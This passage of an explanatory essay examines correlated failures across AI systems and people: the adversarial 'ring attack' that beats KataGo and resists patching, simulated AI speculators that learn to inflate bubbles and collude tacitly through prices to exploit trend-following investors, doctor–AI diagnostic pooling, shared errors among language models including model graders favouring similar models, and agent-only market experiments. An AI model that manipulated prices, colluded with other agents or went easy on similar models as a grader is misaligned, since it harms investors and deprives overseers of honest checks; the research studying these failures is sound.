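2. To choose a move, the attacker looked ahead and used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. The researchers could run this network on any position, but the attacker had no access to its internal settings.
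3. Once the attacker won often enough, the researchers replaced its opponent with a later version of KataGo, and eventually let KataGo search further ahead.

The first attacker the researchers trained won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Human players would have agreed that the attacker's stray stones were lost and removed them, but the scoring rules for computers left them on the board. KataGo had trained on those rules, even if the win could look like a technicality. When the researchers blocked early passes, the attacker lost every game.

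The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and produced the ring attack, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo also chose a losing move in each of five positions taken from games it had lost, even after searching a billion continuations in each.

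The attacker is otherwise a poor player. A Go novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. When the researchers let the public play it on KGS, an online Go server, it settled at a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games.

### The same blind spot in separately built programs

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trick from records of the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on KGS, a customised KataGo, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which would be enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against programs from different teams, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

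The trained attacker itself carried over much less well to other programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even those results are remarkable for such a weak player. Its search still assumed that its opponent would reply as KataGo would, so it kept mispredicting the other programs' moves. The programs share a weakness, but an attacker has to adapt the method to each of them.

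All these programs probably used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and learned from self-play. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by building a program around a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adapted ring attack still beat it in 78% of games.

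That leaves self-play as the most likely cause. A program that rarely builds rings against itself gets little training in judging them. A comment under *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, reports some evidence for this. After a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games began from ring positions, which had probably been far rarer before, its evaluation of many of them changed dramatically within two months.

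A group of models from different suppliers can therefore be less varied than it looks. Buying Go programs from five teams would not have protected anyone from this trick, because all five could have trained their programs in much the same way. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of different strategies, a method used for some programs that play other games, but nobody has shown that this removes the weakness in Go.

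### Defences that stopped only the known attack

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attacker soon won hardly any games against it. But the attacker started winning again each time researchers trained it further against the improved program. The table shows how often the newly trained attackers won.

| Program attacked | Defence | Attacker's wins, 4,096 positions per move | Attacker's wins, 65,536 positions per move |
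|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 97% | Not reported |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months of training on ring positions | 47% | Not reported |
| KataGo, December 2023 | A year of the same training | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | About 17 months of the same training | 75% | 56% |
| Hardened KataGo, January 2024 | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| New program, January 2024 | Vision transformer | Not reported | 78% |

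The researchers trained a different attacker for each version of KataGo, and some attackers turned out better than others. The rising figures after May 2023 therefore do not mean that the defence made KataGo weaker.

To harden KataGo, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training the program to beat it. The program learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the hardened program, then won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Hardening also weakened the program, which lost 66% of its games against the KataGo version it started from.

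Researchers also found an attack that doesn't require a ring of stones. This "gift" attack led the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating the board stopped it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well when it searched further.

Amateurs can stop these attacks practically every time. Against a ring attack, they only have to capture the stones in the middle before they lose the ring. The variants look much the same to a person, but programs that learned to handle one did not reliably handle the next. An attacker needs to find only one ring fight that the program misjudges. The number of possible ring fights is enormous, as KataGo's developer points out in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, because they can differ in the size of the ring,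 the stones inside it and much else.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a newer network design, which combines convolution with a transformer, cut the average probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But this test used the old attacker from Wang and colleagues, and KataGo's own defences also looked good until someone trained a new attacker.

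Nobody seems to have published a test of KataGo versions later than May 2024, so the exact win rates are dated and newer versions may be harder to beat. Even if the latest version has fixed this flaw, the earlier ones showed that a program can be far stronger than any person and still make a blunder a beginner would avoid.

### When variety raises an attacker's costs

An attacker who finds a flaw in one copy of a program can use it against every copy. Suppose a thousand AI agents each manage an account from which an attacker could steal €100, and finding a reliable method costs €60,000. If all the agents are identical, the attacker steals €100,000, for a profit of €40,000. If half of them run on an unrelated model, each half yields €50,000 but needs its own €60,000 method, so neither is worth attacking.

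This protection depends on the two models having different weaknesses. In Go, the original ring attack took about 2,220 days of computing on one graphics processor, and adapting it to the vision transformer took about 410 more, less than a fifth as much. If the second method in the example also cost a fifth of the first, the attacker would pay €72,000 in total and still make €28,000. The transformer was weaker than KataGo, which may have reduced the computing needed to adapt the attack, but using a different network was clearly not much of an obstacle by itself.

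People seem to be a better source of variety, since the ring attack fails against them completely, but an attacker can beat them without a trick by using KataGo, which is free. The table shows how many games an attacker would win against 100 opponents, assuming that amateurs always beat the ring attacker and always lose to KataGo.

| Attacker's method | 100 copies of KataGo | 80 copies and 20 amateurs |
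|---|---|---|
| Ring attack against everyone | 97 | 78 |
| KataGo against everyone | 50 | 60 |
| Ring attack against KataGo, KataGo against amateurs | 97 | 98 |

The 20 amateurs protect the population only if the attacker has a single method or cannot tell the amateurs from the programs. An attacker with both methods does slightly better than before. People therefore make attacks harder in areas where they are themselves hard to beat, which is no longer true of Go. It may not be true of fraud either, because criminals already have easy ways to deceive people. Language-model agents can also be deceived, for example by lying peers, but adding people who can be deceived in other ways does little to protect them.

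People have an advantage once an attack is known. Someone can explain the ring trick to a novice in a minute, whereas 17 months of extra training did not make KataGo safe from it. A beginner could save the game by taking over from KataGo for a few moves, but would have trouble knowing when to step in, because the program's estimate would show a nearly certain win.

### AI speculators who profit from trend followers

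In financial markets, predictable people can attract an attack that would not pay without them. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which AI speculators learned to create price bubbles together and sell to investors who follow trends. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes three kinds of participant:

- A few speculators receive information about what an asset is worth. In the simulations, these are learning programs.
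- Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen.
- Arbitrageurs bet that a wrong price will return to the asset's true value, but they have limited means.

The speculators learn by trial and error, much like the pricing programs in the petrol example, but they also plan, estimating how a trade now will change the market they face later. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, reports that simpler programs, which only react to past results, did not behave this way.

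An invented example shows where the profit comes from. After some good news, a share is worth €100.

1. The speculators buy 1,000 shares between them. This gradually pushes the price to €104, so they pay €102 on average.
2. Trend followers notice the rise and start buying, which lifts the price to €110. Arbitrageurs bet against the bubble but cannot afford to stop it.
3. The speculators sell their shares to the trend followers for an average of €107 and make €5,000.
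4. The buying dries up and the price returns to €100. The trend followers have lost €7,000 on those shares. Of this, €5,000 went to the speculators and €2,000 to the people who sold to them at the start.

Without trend followers, the speculators' own selling would push the price back down, and they would get €102 on average, exactly what they paid. Speculators can also do the reverse, driving the price too low and buying from people who sell because it is falling.

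Such a scheme is hard to sustain. Once the bubble is large, each speculator can gain by selling before the others. While it is small, the others can do little to punish a speculator who drops out, because ending a small bubble does little harm. The programs nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating, by using the price as a signal. In a simpler study by the same researchers, a price beyond a certain threshold showed that someone had stopped cooperating, and the others responded by trading aggressively. The bubble strategies combine several rules of this kind.

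The trend followers lose because their next move is easy to predict and the speculators can trigger it. The model doesn't require them to be human. Goldstein calls them "price followers (or momentum traders)", and many momentum traders are programs. The automated wealth managers in Kohli's simulation, which sold when markets became volatile, could be exploited in a similar way. But people who buy a share because it has been going up are trend followers too, and AI speculators can study their habits in years of price data. Keeping such people in the market would give the speculators someone to exploit and make prices less stable for everyone else.

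Removing them would not make the market safe. In the simpler study, AI speculators learned to hold back from competing with each other, which made trading harder and prices less informative. When there was little random trading, they did this through threats of punishment. When there was a lot, they held back by mistake, because they had learned from a few bad results to avoid aggressive trading, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At levels in between, they competed. A single program may also find ways to manipulate prices if, for example, ten small purchases raise the price by more than one large sale lowers it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) studies an agent in a market where the effect of a trade is not proportional to its size, and warns that learning algorithms can exploit this.

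Goldstein argues that experiments on AI traders carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because the programs have no information about whether they are in a simulation. But the simulated market also has to resemble a real one. In a real market, trend followers might give up after losing money in a few bubbles, and larger funds might bet against a recurring pattern. No market data shows which traders use such algorithms, so nobody can yet tell whether the same pattern occurs outside simulations.

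Goldstein expects human traders to remain because they have sources of information that algorithms lack, although algorithms learn more from prices. A floor broker who knows that a client wants to sell two million shares has such information, but an investor who buys because the price rose yesterday does not. In slides for the same forum, Goldstein (2026) adds that early theoretical work suggests people may still have the advantage in many cases.

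## Medical diagnosis by doctors, AI models and both together

Doctors and AI models both get many difficult cases wrong, which makes medical diagnosis a more ordinary test than Go of whether people and machines make different mistakes. In a study of more than 2,000 cases, mixed groups of doctors and models made better diagnoses than groups of only doctors or only models. But those doctors never saw the models' answers. When people do see an AI's answer before deciding, the pair often does worse than the better of the two would have alone.

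### Pooling the answers of doctors and five AI models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases, each describing a patient's symptoms, history and test results. The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on each other's cases. More than 3,600 doctors, most still in training, had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 and Mistral Large and asked each model for its five most likely diagnoses.

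The groups existed only on a computer, which combined the separate answers as follows:

1. It matched each answer to a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for the same disease counted as one diagnosis.
2. A diagnosis earned 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.
3. The computer multiplied these points by a weight that reflected past accuracy. Each model had its own weight, while all doctors shared one.
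4. It added up the points, and the diagnosis with the most went to the top of the group's list.

Four of the five models did better than the average doctor, and the five together outperformed 85% of doctors. Even so, adding a single doctor improved every model's results, and mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. Adding either of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor.

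The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was missing from a list. The last two rows are calculated from the published overlap between the cases doctors missed and the cases models missed.

| Who missed the correct diagnosis | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| One doctor | 49% |
| One AI model | 34–54%, depending on the model |
| Five doctors with a combined list | 22% |
| One doctor and the best model, both | About 24% |
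| Five doctors and the best model, both | About 15% |

A real mixed group would miss slightly more diagnoses than the last two rows show, because a list of five can leave out a diagnosis that only one member named.

Doctors and models therefore make different mistakes, but their mistakes are correlated. A doctor named the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases but in only about 30% of the cases that the best model missed, so some cases are hard for both. The correlation between their misses works out to about 0.3. That is enough to nearly double the joint misses in Radpour's laboratory-safety example, but not enough to cancel the benefit of a second opinion.

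The size of the benefit is less certain than its existence. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over the routine ones doctors usually see, so Zöller and colleagues treat the improvement as an upper limit for real clinics. Adding doctors also helped the best of the five models least, and all five date from early 2024 or before, so doctors may add less to today's much stronger models.

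### How a weaker member improves a vote

Suppose two models each diagnose 80 out of 100 patients correctly. Both are right about 70 patients, both are wrong about 10, and they disagree about the other 20. A third vote matters only for those 20. A doctor who is right about 12 of them raises the group's score to 82, even if the doctor is right about only 60 of the 100 overall. A third model that always copies the first leaves the group's score at 80, even though it is right about 80 patients itself.

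Ranked lists can also lead to the correct diagnosis when every model's first choice is wrong. In this example, the patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism |
| Model B | Heart failure | Pulmonary embolism |
| Doctor | Pulmonary embolism | None |

With equal weights, the two models alone produce a three-way tie at 1 point each. Adding the doctor, with a weight of only 0.6, raises the embolism to 1.6 points, so it wins. If the doctor had wrongly suggested asthma, it would have received only 0.6 points and the tie would have remained. A mistake does little harm to a group unless other members share it, in which case it can win the vote. Zöller and colleagues found that two models gave the same wrong first answer more often than a model and a doctor did.

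### Different AI models make many of the same mistakes

A group of different AI models would not need the doctor if the models varied enough. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much models vary in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one set, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

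Models from the same company shared more of their errors, as one would expect, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Tempting wrong answers, which attract people too, could make models agree more often than if they guessed at random, but they cannot easily explain why more accurate models agree more.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently are both right or both wrong in 82% of cases, so high agreement proves little by itself. In its simplest form, the measure is

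**(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

If those two models agreed in 91% of cases, their score would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account.

This similarity weakens a group in which models check each other. When Goel and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders favoured models that resembled them. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did clearly better on a test with known answers.

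Shared errors can also lead every employer to reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers' choices had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, but an applicant whom one model underrates is unlikely to be ranked highly by the others.

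Newer results mostly agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The majority vote lost accuracy partly because it counted weak models as much as strong ones, which Zöller and colleagues avoided by weighting the votes.

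The evidence from software is more mixed. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that improvement. Using different models therefore helps, but shared failures still remove more than half of the possible benefit. The programs failed together more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, where a backup is most useful.

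Unlike Kim and Goel, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. Part of the difference may come from Nogueira's measure, which is how many standard deviations the number of shared failures lies above chance. Two weak programs that fail the same five tests out of ten score 3. A strong program that fails only one of those five scores 1 against either of them, although its failures overlap with theirs as much as possible. The question also differed, because Kim and colleagues asked whether two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Strong models might rarely fail together but still give the same wrong answer when they do.

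### People share mistakes too

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the idea with 27 students at two universities. Each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and they were not allowed to discuss it with each other. The programs were very reliable, and six passed all one million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently.

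The students had not copied from each other. Every shared fault that the researchers found in a first analysis involved programs from both universities. Certain parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Some students, for example, had forgotten one of the two ways in which three points can form an angle and still lie on a straight line.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected by chance. The ratio of actual to expected joint failures is lower than it was for the students' programs, but one very poor program accounts for most of the expected ones. Without that program, about 30 joint failures would be expected by chance, and there would still be more than 400. The AI-written programs were therefore probably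 no more independent than the students'.

Voting still reduced failures, with groups of three AI-written programs failing 131 tests on average, compared with 387 for single programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, and the worst group failed 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but not those that many programs shared.

Doctors and other people who make diagnoses also don't err independently. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people without AI were right 67.8% of the time. If three people with that accuracy erred independently, their majority vote would be right 75.6% of the time, but the actual groups were right only 70.5% of the time. They achieved about a third of the improvement expected from independent errors, no better than the AI programs in the software study, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

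*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that independence is a property of a pair, and that the same checker can be independent of one partner but not of another. Doctors may share many mistakes with other doctors and still catch some that every model makes. So the reason to include people in a group is not that they are independent of each other. By the same reasoning, a doctor who reads a model's answer before forming a view is no longer independent of that model.

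### Why advice from an AI often adds less than a separate vote

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. It tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This pattern can go unnoticed in studies that only compare doctors using AI with doctors working without it. Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, but that comparison doesn't show whether the AI alone would have made even fewer errors.

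This seems to contradict Zöller and colleagues, whose mixed groups beat both doctors and models. The most likely explanation is how the answers were combined. In most experiments with AI advice, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides whether to trust it. Zöller and colleagues left that decision to a formula, and the doctors and models didn't influence each other's answers.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgments, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on skin cancer, colonoscopy images, fake videos and other yes-or-no questions. In one, people received the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, a person and the AI answered separately, and a second person who had seen neither answer broke any tie. Separate answers did better in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall.

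The AI and the first person disagreed in about a third of cases. The table shows how often each approach then reached the correct answer.

| How the disagreement ended | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person decided without advice | 71% | 47% |

In 100 typical cases, the AI disagreed in 34, and was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. People given advice would settle about 18 of the 34 disagreements correctly, and a second person would settle about 21 correctly.

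People mostly kept their own answer, whether the AI was right or wrong, and this was a more common problem than copying the AI. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI suggestion, but the AI's help improved their results most for the rarest diseases, where unaided doctors did worst.

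### Fading skills and converging answers

Even if doctors judge each case separately, years of working with AI could make them worse at diagnosis. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards.

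That is a fall of about a fifth within months, in the work these doctors would have to do if the AI stopped working. It is the most direct evidence so far against the assumption that people who stay in a system keep their skills. But the study compared different patients at different times, without random assignment, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload could account for some of the fall.

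AI might also make people's answers more alike. The best-known evidence is from Doshi and Hauser (2024), who asked people to write short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas more highly, but those stories also resembled each other more. Unlike stories, diagnoses can be right or wrong, so greater agreement among doctors can reflect greater accuracy. It weakens the group only when doctors agree on a wrong diagnosis.

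In the cancer experiment, by contrast, people who had AI help while diagnosing shared fewer errors than those without it. *Tool and Trainer?* reports scores of 26 and 47 respectively on its measure of common errors. Some of this difference may be because they made fewer errors overall, but they also gained more from voting together. The AI seems to have removed many of the mistakes that most people make, so the remaining mistakes were more varied. With a worse AI, or people who trusted it more, AI help could have increased shared errors instead.

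The same experiment suggests that using AI only for training might protect or strengthen the skill that constant assistance seems to weaken. Participants who had AI help during training and then worked without it found 74.7% of positive cases, compared with 70.6% for those who had help only during the task.

### Keeping judgements separate

The simplest safeguard is to record the doctor's answer before showing the AI's. Berger and colleagues' approach adds a second person who sees neither answer. Both people practise deciding without help, which might also slow the loss of skill. This approach costs more, because 22% to 49% of cases needed the second person, depending on the task. A hospital could give that role to its best diagnosticians, because the best diagnosticians improved the results most.

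Separate votes help only if people are accurate enough. If all errors are independent, separate votes beat the AI alone only when people's odds of being right exceed the square root of the AI's odds. An AI that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so people need odds better than 3 to 1, which means being right more than 75% of the time.

| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy people need to improve on it |
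|---|---|
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 91% |

People who share some of the AI's errors have to be even more accurate to improve the group's diagnoses. A weaker doctor can therefore improve on a strong model, but can improve on an almost perfect one only if the group gives the doctor's vote less weight. As models improve, the everyday benefit of adding people will probably shrink, and the case for keeping them will depend more on rare failures.

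When the AI was right, having doctors and the AI vote separately was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than having the AI advise doctors, but when the AI was wrong, it was 11.9 points less accurate. If those gaps stayed the same, separate votes would be better as long as the AI was right more than 53% of the time. After a rare failure, such as a faulty update that made the AI wrong about most patients, advised doctors with the final say would do better because they tend to stick to their own view.

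Hospitals could also check whether their doctors are increasingly making the same mistakes as the AI. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses a machine's own errors with how often they miss errors from other sources. In Zöller and colleagues' study, a doctor missed 70% of the cases that the best model missed and 49% of all cases, which gives a similar ratio of about 1.4. If that ratio rose towards 2 after a hospital introduced AI, its doctors would be missing almost everything the model missed, and keeping them would no longer protect patients from the model's mistakes.

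## Experiments with groups made only of language-model agents

In the diagnosis studies, doctors and models answered separately, and a computer combined their answers. Agents that trade with each other or share a codebase also react to each other, so a group can behave in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal. Researchers have studied such groups in laboratory markets and shared software projects. The markets allow the best comparison with people, who have played the same games. Groups of identical agents often kept prices steadier than people did, but some produced larger bubbles, and groups of different models were harder to predict.

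### Twenty copies of one model

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a market game in which people usually create price bubbles. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 periods, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the organisers buy back every share for 14.

A share is worth 14 throughout the game. It pays an average dividend of 0.7 per period, the same amount that 14 in cash earns in interest, so the dividends alone don't justify a higher price. Someone might still pay 20 in the hope of reselling at 25.

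Each market had 20 copies of one model, all with the same instructions. The researchers also ran 19 markets with people. They measured mispricing by the mean squared difference between the price and 14. The square root of that number is roughly the typical gap.

| Traders | Mean squared difference | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 1.8 |
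| Mistral Large | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | 5.1 |
| People (average price) | 429.8 | 20.7 |

Even the worst model's prices stayed far closer to the true value than people's did. Grok-2 and Mistral produced bubbles that burst, though these were smaller than people's, and Gemini's copies didn't buy even when the price fell well below 14. The agents' strategies also varied less than people's. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports the same lack of variety in a forecasting game with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although those models reproduced the broad pattern of human prices.

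### When forecasts set the price

A different game gave much less reassuring results. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where six agents only forecast prices, for 50 periods, and earn more the more accurate they are. Their forecasts for the next period determine the current price:

**price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05**

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's true value. If everyone keeps forecasting 150, the price is about 146, and each agent earns about 60% of the maximum reward even though its forecast is two and a half times the true value. An agent can therefore do well with a wrong forecast if the others make the same mistake, whereas in the game with the buy-back, someone who pays too much and fails to resell loses money.

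Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. In the original experiment, published in 2008, people had produced bubbles in five of the six markets. Four models (o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B) produced bubbles in every run and Qwen3-32B in 40% of runs, while the other ten never did. OLMO-Think's prices peaked at about 954 on average, or 15.9 times the true value, which was close to the limit because agents could not forecast more than 1,000. The human markets peaked at about 790 on average.

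Saxena and colleagues think bubbles need models of middling ability that also make bold forecasts. Weaker models did not extrapolate rising prices well enough, while GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models worked out the value of 60 and stayed at or very near it. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning. Some of the stronger models recognised the 2008 experiment, which might have helped them avoid bubbles, but o3 also recognised it and still produced a bubble every time.

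The researchers then put six different models in one market. Only two of them had produced bubbles in single-model markets, yet the mixed market had a bubble in about half of 50 runs. In 12% of runs, prices were fairly calm for 25 periods before becoming unstable.

The formula shows why a sensible majority may not hold the price down. Suppose four agents forecast 60 and two forecast 300. The average forecast is 140 and the price is about 136. The four cautious agents are right about the asset's value but earn nothing, because their forecasts are too far from the price. They can earn more by raising their forecasts, which pushes the price up further.

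When researchers placed either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini-3-Flash among five Qwen3-14B agents, the added agent first forecast 60 and then began to follow the trend. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict what the others would forecast, and earned 536 points a period while the Qwen agents earned 388. It also made bubbles grow and burst faster, while GPT-5 Mini slowed them down. An agent that is better at predicting other agents can therefore profit while making the market less stable.

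Henning and colleagues also ran three markets with four agents from each of their six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third had a smaller bubble than people typically produce. Three runs are too few to estimate how often such markets produce bubbles, but the results are consistent with the larger experiment.

### An auction that ran out of time

Prices can also fail to settle even without a bubble. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran an auction with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, in which each trader knew only its own limit. A buyer might pay at most $2.75, for example, and a seller might accept no less than $1.25. With the limits used, the market works best if six pairs trade at about $2, but no trader has enough information to calculate this.

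The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that human traders usually find the right price within a few rounds. The table compares the final (fifth) round of one of Smith's experiments with the average of ten runs for each model.

| Traders | Trades (ideal: 6) | Spread of prices around $2 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1962 | 6 | 3.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
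| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |

The agents mostly haggled in steps of one cent. If the best offer to buy is $1.50 and the best offer to sell is $2.50, closing the gap for a single trade takes 100 such steps, a third of the 300 turns in a round. GPT-5.4 usually waited until the gap had almost disappeared, and many rounds ended before its copies had traded. Struski and colleagues concede that longer rounds might have allowed more trades, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the agents were slow to trade than that they were unable to.

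More intelligence may not help much in these auctions. *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders* (Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, 2022) describes simulations from 1993 in which programs that made random offers, and only had to avoid trading at a loss, achieved 99% of the possible gains in the same general type of auction. The language models' problem seems to be a reluctance to close deals, which may be why the smallest model did best.

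The three experiments differ too much to show whether all-agent markets work better or worse than human ones. Agents did best when each could calculate the right price alone and profit from acting on it. They had more trouble when the reward depended on agreeing with others, or when the group had to discover a price that nobody knew. Real financial markets have all of these features and also involve news, which none of the experiments included.

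### People and programs in the same market

None of these experiments put people and language-model agents in the same market, and nobody seems to have published an asset-market experiment that does. Older studies with simpler programs are the closest substitute.

The best known of these studies, *Bubbles in hybrid markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2018), is mostly about expectations. It found that bubbles were clearly smaller when people thought a program might be trading with them. Each market had six traders. The researchers told some groups that everyone was human and others that a program might be taking part, but no program traded in any of the groups they compared. The difference between the two kinds of group was about 30% of the average mispricing. People may have expected a program to trade sensibly and to be hard to exploit.

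A third set of 12 markets did contain a program, which offered to sell at the asset's true value and to buy for slightly less. Farjam and Kirchkamp's 2015 working paper covers these markets only briefly in an appendix, because the researchers included them mainly to be able to say truthfully that a program might be present. The study is therefore weak evidence about how a program affects a market, though it is good evidence about how people behave when they suspect one is present.

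The effect may not be reliable either. *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) cites two later experiments in which announcing that a program might be trading made no difference to prices. In the paper's own experiment, students traded by hand and, in 13 sessions, could also launch simple programs that bought or sold at a chosen price. Bubbles were as large and as common in those sessions as in the four without programs.

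Early trading had more sudden price jumps with programs, but the increase was statistically clear only when the researchers penalised students who did not launch one. In one session, students launched 35 programs in the first period and quickly stopped many of them, which made prices jump. Trades that involved an order placed by hand were less likely to be part of a crash, which is some support for keeping people. But small orders that people placed to accept an existing offer were more likely to be part of a sudden price rise. These are correlations, and people may have avoided trading by hand when prices were falling.

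Bao and colleagues also describe a 2001 experiment by Das and colleagues with six people and six programs in an auction like Smith's. Prices settled more slowly than in markets of only people or only programs. In a 2010 experiment by Feldman and Friedman, people made prices less stable in markets with five people and five programs, but had no clear effect when there were 25 or more programs. People sometimes did better than programs during crashes. They also tended to sell faster after a loss, which may protect the seller but adds to the selling.

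These studies give little reason to expect that a few human traders would calm a market full of agents. But the programs in them could not read news or explain their actions, and people might behave differently toward an agent that can do both.

### Thirty agents with the same idea

Markets restrict agents to a few kinds of action, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave groups of agents much more freedom. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that copies of the same model often made the same choice from an enormous number of possibilities. When 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, 18 chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their branch, a separate working copy of the code. Agents that had to write a story on any subject repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

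The same habit did damage when agents shared a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with little capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. Asking that often might have worked for a single agent, but it worked badly when all of them did it.

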